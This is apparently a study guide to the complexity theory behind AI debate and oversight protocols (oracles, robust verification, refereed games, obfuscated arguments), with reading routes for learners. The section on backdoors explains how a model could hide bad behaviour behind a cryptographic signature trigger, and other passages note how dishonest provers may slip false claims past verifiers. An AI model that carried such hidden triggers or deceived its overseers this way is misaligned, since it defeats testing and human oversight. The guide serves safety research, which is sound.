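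The problem is to decide whether the oracle answers "yes" to an odd number of the strings of length n. An algorithm can do this with little memory by querying the oracle on each string in turn and tracking whether the number of "yes" answers so far is odd. Suppose n is 100 and a verifier makes at most a million queries.

1. There are about 10^30 strings, so the verifier almost never asks about some of them. Pick one of these.
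2. Change the oracle's answer for that string. If the total was odd, it is now even, so the prover's claim that it is odd has become false.
3. Let the prover behave exactly as before. The verifier can notice the change only by asking about that one string.
4. If the verifier accepted the true claim with probability above 2/3, it now accepts the false one with almost the same probability.

The verifier is therefore wrong for at least one of the two oracles. Chang and colleagues show that, once n is large enough, any given verifier fails for at least a third of all oracles. The chance that it is right at every length is zero.

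Their result extends to several cooperating provers, who can also keep their old strategy when the oracle changes. In a short note, Goldreich (2003), a co-author, emphasises a stronger version, that with a random oracle, interactive proofs can't even handle all of coNP, the class of claims that no solution exists.

A debate can settle the odd-or-even question with one query. Alice and Bob halve the set of strings in each round, as in the debate about counting primes, and after 100 rounds the judge asks the oracle about the one string left.

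Chang and colleagues were interested in Bennett and Gill's proposal that whatever holds for almost every oracle also holds without one. The separation of IP from PSPACE for almost every oracle was a counterexample, since the two classes are equal when there is no oracle. Complexity theorists saw this as a reason not to infer too much from oracle results. Irving argues that a protocol with a human judge really does have an oracle, so the oracle result is the one that matters for debate.

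### Why the proof for debate still works

In Irving and colleagues' proof that debate can decide every problem in PSPACE, Alice and Bob choose only zeros and ones, so the proof works without values such as 5 and 7. In the contract example, Alice decides whether to include the first clause, Bob decides about the second, and the lawyer reads an actual contract.

The proof that TQBF is complete for PSPACE needs only one change to work with an oracle. If a step of the computation queries the oracle, the part of the formula that checks that step has to include the same query. Irving regards the theorem as little more than the definition of PSPACE written as a game.

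He gives similar replacements for two larger classes:

| Class | Without an oracle | With an oracle |
|---|---|---|
| PSPACE | One prover | Two competing provers |
| NEXP | Two cooperating provers who can't communicate | Two competing provers, with cross-examination |
| RE | Two cooperating provers who share entangled quantum particles | Two competing provers who can point to places in a table of unlimited size |

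RE contains the problems whose "yes" answers a program can eventually confirm, such as whether a given program ever stops. Irving includes it partly for amusement, since no computer has unlimited memory.

The results in the right-hand column assume that both competitors play optimally. Irving leaves open whether cooperating provers could reach PSPACE with an oracle instead. Chang and colleagues' result implies that they can't in the standard model, where the provers are separate and the verifier tosses coins.

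Irving calls his rule a heuristic and allows exceptions. He hasn't defined exactly which results fail to relativise, and he would welcome an application that broke the rule, because methods that don't relativise are often more powerful. The rule applies only when the verifier is something like a person. If a program can check the answer, as with self-proving models, polynomials may be useful.

A result that relativises may still be of little use, because a single oracle can represent the limits of human intuition but not those of the AI systems. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* therefore uses two oracles.

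### Doing without the second debater

*How to Avoid Debate*, an ICML 2026 paper, is the main challenge to Irving's view. Its premise is that debate needs two equally capable AI systems, at least one of which is truthful. Equal ability matters less for Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocols, in which the honest debater can beat a much stronger opponent. But no debate protocol helps if both debaters are dishonest.

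Chen and colleagues accept that a single prover can't handle every computation with an oracle. They cite *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024), which proves that short arguments are impossible for computations that query a random oracle, even if the arguments are interactive and only have to be sound against polynomial-time provers. In the odd-or-even problem, for example, the verifier would have to check every answer. But Barbara and colleagues note that researchers have built such arguments for other kinds of oracle. Chen and colleagues therefore restrict either the computation or the oracle.

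#### Computations that tolerate a few errors

Chen and colleagues call a computation ε-robust if its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. Suppose a procedure reviews 10,000 studies and outputs "caffeine helps students" if more than half find an effect. If 6,000 do, changing 500 of the answers doesn't change the output. But the definition applies to every input, so the procedure isn't 5% robust if it might also have to review studies split 5,010 to 4,990.

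The simplest protocol works as follows for a computation that is 1% robust.

1. The prover carries out the whole computation and records every question to the oracle and every answer. It sends the verifier a short fingerprint of the record, made with a hash tree, so that it can't change an entry later without being caught.
2. The prover shows that it knows a record that matches the fingerprint and makes the computation output "yes". It does this with a method Kilian published in 1992.
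3. The verifier picks 200 entries at random. The prover reveals them, and the verifier puts those 200 questions to the oracle. It rejects if any answer differs.

If more than 1% of the recorded answers are wrong, the chance that 200 checks miss all of them is at most about 13%. About 1,375 checks would reduce that chance to one in a million. If no more than 1% are wrong, robustness guarantees that the output is still right. The number of checks needed does not depend on how many answers were recorded.

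This avoids the problem at (5, 7) by separating the human answers from the rest of the computation. Kilian's method relies on PCPs, but the prover uses it only for the part that can be written as a circuit, and the verifier asks people only real questions.

Chen and colleagues prove four main theorems. In the table, D is the depth of the circuit, d is the number of levels of follow-up questions, and n is the length of the input. Where σ appears, the chance of error is 2^-σ. "About" means the table leaves out logarithmic factors.

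| Theorem | Assumption | Sound against | Queries | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | Robust computation, no follow-up questions | Any prover | O(σ/ε) | About D |
| 4.5 | Robust computation | Any prover | About σd/ε | About dD |
| 4.10 | Robust computation | Polynomial-time provers | O(1/ε) | O(1) |
| 5.4 | Low-degree oracle | Polynomial-time provers | 1 | O(log n) |

Theorem 4.10 gives the protocol with the fingerprint. Theorems 4.1 and 4.5 instead use interactive proofs of proximity, where the verifier reads a few places in a long record and rejects if the record is far from every valid one. The verifier then uses the GKR protocol to confirm that the prover asked the right questions.

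Follow-up questions make this harder, because a few wrong answers early on can lead to several sets of later questions. The prover could wait to see which entries the verifier requests and then choose the most convenient set. To prevent this, the prover must send a checksum of the answers at each level before the verifier requests any entries.

#### Oracles that behave like polynomials

Theorem 5.4 drops robustness and assumes that a low-degree polynomial gives the oracle's answers. The prover encodes its questions as a polynomial G and the answers as a polynomial F. The verifier picks a random point u and checks that F(u) is the oracle's answer to G(u). If F is wrong anywhere, it is wrong at almost every point, so one query is enough.

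G(u) will usually not be a real question, just as (5, 7) is not a real contract. Chen and colleagues deal with this by assuming that everyone can query the oracle at such points. When the oracle is human judgement, this assumes away the problem Irving raised. The assumption is more plausible for a database, since any table of zeros and ones can be extended to a polynomial. But someone the verifier trusts would have to provide the polynomial's values, each of which may depend on every entry in the table. Chen and colleagues present the theorem as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine learning model could learn.

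#### Does this answer Irving?

The standard theory carries over to debate for robust computations, because the oracle can be any black box with fixed answers. This is consistent with the theorem of Chang and colleagues, because the odd-or-even problem isn't robust at all, since changing any one of the oracle's answers changes the output.

It is unclear how many useful tasks are robust. Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks robust through redundancy, such as by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. Simple repetition doesn't help with a long chain of reasoning. Suppose a conclusion needs 1,000 answers to be right, and the prover's record has nine people's answers to each question. Five wrong answers to one question are enough to change the conclusion, but they are only 1 in 1,800 of the total. The fingerprint protocol would need more than 3,600 checks to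 catch them, while the verifier could have asked the original 1,000 questions instead. In a debate, Bob would name the faulty step. Chen and colleagues list a formal theory of redundancy as an open problem.

In prover-estimator debate, an unstable argument can hurt only an honest debater. The robustness assumption protects the verifier, so if a computation isn't robust, a dishonest prover may get a false claim accepted by putting a few wrong answers in the right places.

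Another difficulty is that people don't always give the same answer. An honest AI system that predicts each human answer correctly 99% of the time would pass all 200 checks only about 13% of the time. Allowing a few mismatches might fix this, but the published protocol rejects after a single mismatch. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocol for varying answers already allows for disagreement between people.

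Chen and colleagues haven't tested their protocols on real oversight tasks. The verifier also needs a description of the computation, so their results don't cover tasks that people don't know how to do. They list both as future work.

### What the books leave out about competing provers

None of the four main books has a section on competing provers whom the verifier questions privately. Arora and Barak cover alternation, in which both sides see every move, and provers who cooperate. Sipser also covers alternation, and Thaler also covers cooperating provers. This coverage is enough for most debate papers, because the debaters normally see each other's statements.

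Complexity theorists call protocols with private questions "refereed games". In *Competing-Provers Protocols for Circuit Evaluation* (2014), Kol and Raz credit the model to Feige, Shamir and Tennenholtz. The paper's introduction is a good place to start, since it states the main results in a few pages.

In 1997 Feige and Kilian proved that one-round refereed games decide exactly the problems in PSPACE. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the input size, the games decide exactly EXP, the problems solvable in exponential time. EXP contains PSPACE and is contained in NEXP, the class that debate reaches with cross-examination. Unlike the copies of a debater in cross-examination, a prover in a refereed game remembers its earlier answers and can adapt to them.

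Feige and Kilian's work also shows that a result with two competing provers doesn't necessarily relativise. According to *Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers*, their protocol for EXP is based on arithmetisation. The catalogue entry *Class Description* states that the class of refereed games is contained in EXP relative to every oracle, but gives their equality only for the case without an oracle. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the techniques behind Feige and Kilian's shorter protocols for PSPACE as algebraic and non-relativising. Debate researchers therefore can't assume that these protocols will shorten a debate with a human judge.

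In the 1990s, Condon, Feigenbaum, Lund and Shor proved that every problem in PSPACE has a debate in which the judge tosses about log n coins and reads only a constant number of bits. The theorem is a counterpart to the PCP theorem, but it would save a human judge little reading compared with the simpler formula game where Bob names a false bracket. In that game, the judge has to read the bracket's number, which takes about 20 bits if there are a million brackets.

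Canetti, Riva and Rothblum applied competing provers to cloud computing, where a customer sends the same computation to two providers and can rely on the result if at least one is honest. Their 2012 paper has a one-round protocol, similar to one that Kol and Raz found independently, in which the number of bits exchanged is proportional to the circuit's depth, up to logarithmic factors.

Kol and Raz show that extra rounds reduce the communication. With r rounds, it grows with the rth root of the circuit's depth, so at depth 64 the factor is 64 with one round, 8 with two and 4 with three. But the verifier needs the value, at a random point, of a polynomial that encodes the input. If the input consisted of human judgements, this would raise the same problem as the contract.

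### Which chapters this makes essential

For now, Irving's rule is a good guide to what someone studying debate needs to know. Chen and colleagues give a stronger reason to learn about polynomials than the debate papers do, but their methods depend more on GKR and short arguments than on the proof that IP = PSPACE.

| Priority | What to read |
|---|---|
| Essential | PSPACE, oracles and alternation: Sipser 8.3, 9.2 and 10.3, or Arora and Barak 3.4, 4.2 and 5.3 |
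| Useful | Sum-check and GKR: Thaler 4.1 and 4.6, after his Chapters 2 and 3 |
| Useful | Provers questioned separately: Arora and Barak 8.5 |
| Useful for *How to Avoid Debate* | Thaler's explanation in Chapter 9 of how to turn a PCP into a short argument |
| Optional | Full proofs of IP = PSPACE and the PCP theorem: Arora and Barak 8.3 and Chapter 22 |
| Optional | Polynomial commitments: Thaler 14–16, for Theorem 5.4 |

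Sipser's section on oracles concerns P and NP, so readers should follow it with the odd-or-even proof by Chang and colleagues.

Sum-check, GKR and short arguments would belong in the essential group if there were a general way to make long arguments robust without asking people more questions than the original task required. They would also belong there if experiments showed that many realistic oversight tasks are already robust enough for a few hundred checks. A polynomial that accurately predicted human judgement would not be enough for Theorem 5.4, because the verifier would also need a trustworthy way to evaluate it at points that don't correspond to any real question.

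## In what order to study

Newcomers have to decide whether to begin with complexity classes, protocols, cryptography or the debate papers. Nobody seems to have compared these orders in a study or surveyed people who have tried them. The closest evidence is the feedback on the Iliad Intensive, but that feedback doesn't cover the order of topics.

### Advice, syllabuses and learners' accounts

Explicit advice on the order of study is scarce, and none of it is about debate. In *Learning Complexity on Your Own* (2024), a post on the Computational Complexity blog, a reader asks how an outsider can follow research in the field and find a topic. The blogger suggests "a backwards approach", which presumably means starting from research and working back to the background. This reader already knew a good deal of mathematics and theoretical computer science, at a level somewhere between Sipser's textbook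 and Arora and Barak's, so the advice may not suit someone who is new to PSPACE.

*Resources for Learning Computational Complexity Theory* follows a more traditional order: proof writing and discrete mathematics, then models of computation, then Arora and Barak alongside Part Three of Sipser. For videos, it recommends the second half of O'Donnell's undergraduate course and the first half of his graduate course. Cryptography comes at the end, as one of several subjects to try next. The author reports that watching someone work through an example can build an intuition for a result that a student might otherwise doubt each time a similar case comes up.

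A syllabus is weaker evidence about what order to follow when studying alone, because the teacher chose its order for students who met the prerequisites and could ask questions. Kalai teaches cryptography after IP = PSPACE and, according to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Doubly Efficient Interactive Proofs*, covers the full GKR protocol in her second three-hour session. A course on probabilistic proofs at EPFL, a Swiss university, assumes students know some algorithms and complexity theory. It covers PCPs before interactive oracle proofs, which combine features of PCPs and interactive proofs.

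Learners' accounts are even less informative. *TCS Resources* lists what helped one person most when they were starting, and that person found that other beginners in theory used much the same books. The list has more than thirty entries, from Arora and Barak to research blogs, but no suggested order. In *Quantum Computing Since Democritus, Aaronson*, a reader describes picking up Aaronson's book after seeing him give an inspiring talk called "AI Safety and Theoretical Computer Science". That suggests an application can motivate someone to learn the theory, but not that they learn it better that way.

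| Source | Kind of evidence | Order |
|---|---|---|
| *Learning Complexity on Your Own* | Advice | Backwards, for a reader with a solid background |
| *Resources for Learning Computational Complexity Theory* | Advice | Discrete mathematics, models of computation, complexity, then cryptography |
| Thaler | Advice | Randomness and polynomials, then protocols |
| Williams's course at MIT | Syllabus | Eleven weeks of complexity, then interactive proofs |
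| Kalai | Syllabus | Interactive proofs, efficient provers, IP = PSPACE, then cryptography |
| EPFL | Syllabus | Complexity (assumed), PCPs, then interactive oracle proofs |
| MIT's *Cryptography and Machine Learning* | Syllabus | Basic cryptography, interactive proofs, self-proving models, then debate |
| The Alignment Project | Reading list | Papers only |
| *TCS Resources* | Learner's account | None stated |
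| *Quantum Computing Since Democritus, Aaronson* | Learner's account | A talk on AI safety, then a book on complexity |

For debate research, the dependencies between proofs are a better guide to study order than the order used in courses. Teachers tend to start with their own subject, which may not be the best starting point for debate. Complexity theorists teach complexity classes first, and people who design proof systems teach protocols first.

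### What debate researchers advise

Irving, Brown-Cohen, Barnes and Christiano don't seem to have published a reading order for newcomers or recommended a textbook. Barak is a partial exception. He and Arora advise readers of their book to cover Chapters 1, 2 and 7 before the rest, but they wrote that for students of complexity in general, years before anyone proposed debate as a training method.

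In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Irving says that Resolution, the alignment research group he co-founded, is looking for machine learning engineers and very strong mathematicians, computer scientists and physicists. He values "definitional creativity", the ability to find the right way to model a problem. AI systems are already good at proving conjectures and finding counterexamples, so he expects people to spend more time on definitions. He also hopes that the mathematics will turn out to be shallow, because a theory that took decades to build would come too late.

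If Irving is right, newcomers should spend more time on why soundness, oracles and efficient provers are defined as they are, and less on long proofs. They still need to work through some proofs to see what a definition rules out. He also points out that some of the most famous results in complexity theory, such as relativisation, are obstacles, which is a reason to study at least one impossibility proof early.

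### Are Turing machines necessary before protocols?

Newcomers can study protocols without knowing how a Turing machine works. In her first lecture, Kalai moves from NP to interactive proofs using little more than a matrix product and some facts about polynomials. To follow the graph non-isomorphism protocol, a reader needs to know only about graphs and coin tosses.

Turing machines become important when a judge has to check one step of a computation. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocol with cross-examination, Alice writes down every step and Bob names a faulty one. If one step could be a line of Python that adds up a million numbers, the judge would have to read a million numbers to check it. A Turing machine reads and changes only one cell at a time, so the sum takes many more steps, but the judge can check any of them by reading a few symbols.

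Sipser's Section 3.1 is enough background on Turing machines. *Resources for Learning Computational Complexity Theory* recommends a video course as background. The first half of the course goes from finite state machines to Turing machines. The second half covers computability, and a reader studying debate needs only the part about translating one problem into another.

### When to study cryptography

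Interactive proofs came out of cryptography. Kalai tells her class that Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff wanted proofs that reveal nothing about why a claim is true, and had to change the model of proof to get them. A reader can still work through the three main theory papers on debate without a course in cryptography, but three research topics do require some knowledge of it.

#### Obfuscated arguments

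In the 80,000 Hours interview, Irving says obfuscated arguments still have no good solution. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes an approach that borrows an idea from cryptography.

Suppose an AI system solves a problem in 1,000 steps, but each step takes another 1,000 to explain in terms a person can judge. The full argument has a million steps. In a two-level debate, Alice writes the 1,000 original steps, Bob names a faulty one, and Alice explains only that one, so she writes 2,000 steps in all. But if one of her original steps is false and neither debater knows which, Bob may have to check the explanations of all 1,000, which total a million steps.

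The proposed remedy is to let Bob challenge Alice with related problems whose answers he has planted. Cryptographers call this kind of hidden shortcut a trapdoor. In the RSA-2048 example, Alice claims that the number has no prime factor below X and none above X. Bob could secretly choose two large primes, multiply them, and ask Alice whether the product has a prime factor below some other number, Y. He knows the answer because he chose the primes. If yes and no are equally likely and Alice can only guess, she will get all twenty of twenty questions right about once in a million attempts. The judge wouldn't learn from her failure which of her claims about RSA-2048 is false, but would learn that she had no way of knowing they were true.

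The planted problems have to be about as hard as the original. If they are easier, Alice can pass without being able to solve the original, and if they are harder, an honest Alice may fail. Cryptographers have long experience generating problems that are hard for everyone except the person who made them. It is less clear how Bob would plant the answer to a physics puzzle, and the approach doesn't work for every kind of problem.

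#### Backdoors and single-prover protocols

Researchers working on backdoors need to study cryptography from the start. A digital signature is a short string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. Someone could build a model that behaves normally unless part of its input is a valid signature on the rest. Testers without the key would almost never trigger the bad behaviour, however many inputs they tried. To prove this, a researcher has to show that anyone who could find a trigger could also forge signatures. This kind of argument is standard in cryptography courses, but the debate papers don't teach it.

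Chen and colleagues also replace the second debater with cryptographic tools (hash trees and short arguments). Thaler covers both well enough for a first reading of their paper.

Most people should therefore read Brown-Cohen and colleagues' paper first, then study cryptography if they choose one of these topics. *TCS Resources* lists Katz and Lindell's *Introduction to Modern Cryptography*, and says that Goldreich's two volumes on the foundations of cryptography are not fully up to date. *Resources for Learning Computational Complexity Theory* recommends Boneh and Shoup's free graduate textbook, with *The Joy of Cryptography* as a gentler alternative.

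### When to attempt the first debate paper

It makes sense to read Irving and colleagues' paper twice. Most of it requires no complexity theory, including an experiment in which two AI agents debate what digit is in a handwritten image. They take turns revealing pixels to a classifier that never sees the whole image. Zhao and Kang (2026), in *Self-proving LLM (contd.)*, report the results in their notes on the MIT course:

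| Pixels revealed | Accuracy with random pixels | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% |

A machine learning engineer can understand this experiment on the first day and will then know what the theory is for. The reader can leave the table matching debates to complexity classes until after proving that TQBF is PSPACE-complete.

Reading about debate in a course doesn't replace the second reading. Zhao and Kang cover debate in the thirteenth lecture, after interactive proofs and self-proving models. They state the comparison with NP and PSPACE without proving it, and give doubly-efficient debate one sentence.

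*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* is an easier introduction to Brown-Cohen and colleagues' work than the paper itself. It introduces oracles using a review of caffeine research as an example, then gives the main protocol in three steps. Someone who knows P, NP and Sipser's section on oracles can follow it.

### Three routes

No source lays out a full route to the debate papers, so these three routes are inferences based on which proofs depend on which. Each stage ends with a theorem that the reader should be able to prove without looking at the book. The routes have no time estimates because nobody has published figures for people studying this material on their own.

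#### A machine learning engineer

This route is for someone who can program, knows basic probability and has trained neural networks, but has rarely written a proof.

| Stage | Read | Be able to prove | Paper then within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sipser 0; Thaler 2; the opening of Sipser 10.4 | A cheating prover passes k rounds of the graph non-isomorphism protocol with probability at most 2^-k | Hammond and Adam-Day |
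| 2 | Sipser 1.2, 3.1, the part of 3.2 on nondeterminism, 5.3 and 7.1–7.4 | Satisfiability is complete for NP | The short debates in Irving and colleagues' table |
| 3 | Sipser 8.1–8.3 and 10.3 | TQBF is complete for PSPACE | The rest of Irving and colleagues; Barnes and Christiano |
| 4 | Sipser 9.2 | P and NP differ relative to some oracle | *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*; Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocols for consistent answers |
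| 5 | Arora and Barak A.2 | The Chernoff bound | Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocol for varying answers |
| 6 | Sipser 9.3; Arora and Barak 12.5; Hazan on online gradient descent | The bound on online gradient descent | *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* |

The route starts with a protocol because its proof is short and leads straight to a paper with experiments. Stage 2 is the biggest jump in difficulty, and engineers who find it too hard should do more of Sipser's exercises before going on to PSPACE.

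Stage 6 returns to more familiar material. The bound on online gradient descent limits how far its average loss can exceed that of the best fixed decision. This limit shrinks as one over the square root of the number of rounds, so running 100 times as many rounds makes it ten times smaller.

An engineer who wants to run experiments could stop after Stage 3. In comments on later work, Irving writes that experiments since the original debate paper have been too underpowered to detect obfuscated arguments. He wants more studies with human participants and more datasets that test for the problem. Designing these requires a good understanding of how obfuscated arguments work, but not of the proof about prover-estimator debate.

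#### A mathematics graduate

Mathematicians can read proofs quickly but may never have measured how long a computation takes. They can use Arora and Barak from the start.

| Stage | Read | Be able to prove | Paper then within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arora and Barak 1.1–1.6 and 2.1–2.3 | Satisfiability is complete for NP | The short debates in Irving and colleagues' table |
| 2 | Arora and Barak 4.1–4.2 and 5.1–5.3 | Debate decides exactly the problems in PSPACE | The rest of Irving and colleagues; Barnes and Christiano |
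| 3 | Arora and Barak 3.4, 7.1 and 8.1; the odd-or-even proof by Chang and colleagues | For almost every oracle, some problem in PSPACE has no interactive proof | Brown-Cohen and colleagues |
| 4 | Thaler 4.1; the part of Goldreich's primer on interactive proofs | The sum-check protocol's error is at most vd/\|F\| | Hammond and Adam-Day |
| 5 | Arora and Barak 6.1 and 12.5; Hazan on online gradient descent | The bound on online gradient descent | *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* |

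The MAA's review describes the first eleven chapters of Arora and Barak as the basics. This route stays within those chapters, except for Section 12.5. Mathematicians who read the book straight through would reach quantum computing before they had opened a debate paper.

The impossibility proof comes before sum-check so that readers know the limits of polynomial methods before learning them. Sum-check then helps explain why the completeness theorem for prover-estimator debate requires that Alice can answer every subclaim correctly. Irving explains that, without this condition, someone could rewrite a problem as a polynomial over a finite field and always find plenty of independent evidence, which would make the argument stable.

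This works because a low-degree polynomial that is wrong anywhere is wrong at almost every point, so its value at each random point is a separate piece of evidence. But with 100 variables, computing one of these values may take 2^100 steps. Alice couldn't do that many, so the condition rules out the trick. A reader who hasn't studied sum-check could follow the proof of the theorem and still not see why the condition is there.

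#### A theoretical computer scientist

Theorists who already know PSPACE, oracles and interactive proofs can follow the "backwards approach" and begin with the papers.

| Stage | Read | Be able to prove | Paper then within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arora and Barak 5.3, as revision | Debate decides exactly the problems in PSPACE | Irving and colleagues; Barnes and Christiano |
| 2 | *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* | With cross-examination, an honest debater can win in O(T log T) steps | Brown-Cohen and colleagues |
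| 3 | Zhao and Kang; Hazan on online gradient descent; Arora and Barak 12.5 | The bound on online gradient descent | *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* |
| 4 | Thaler 4.6 and his explanation in Chapter 9 of short arguments | If more than a fraction ε of the recorded answers are wrong, k random checks all miss them with probability at most (1 − ε)^k | Chen and colleagues |

Machine learning may be the largest gap in a theorist's knowledge. Zhao and Kang's notes help here because they define next-token probability and the gradient step before using either in a theorem. The theorem bounds how many honest conversations a model needs to imitate before it can prove its own answers. This number grows with 1/ε², so halving the permitted error ε requires four times as many conversations.

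The notes also explain why learning from a verifier's feedback can fail. If the model is so weak at first that the verifier rejects everything it produces, it has no successful conversations to learn from, so people usually train it on some honest conversations first. Complexity theorists are used to proving that a winning strategy exists, but a debater also has to find that strategy during training.
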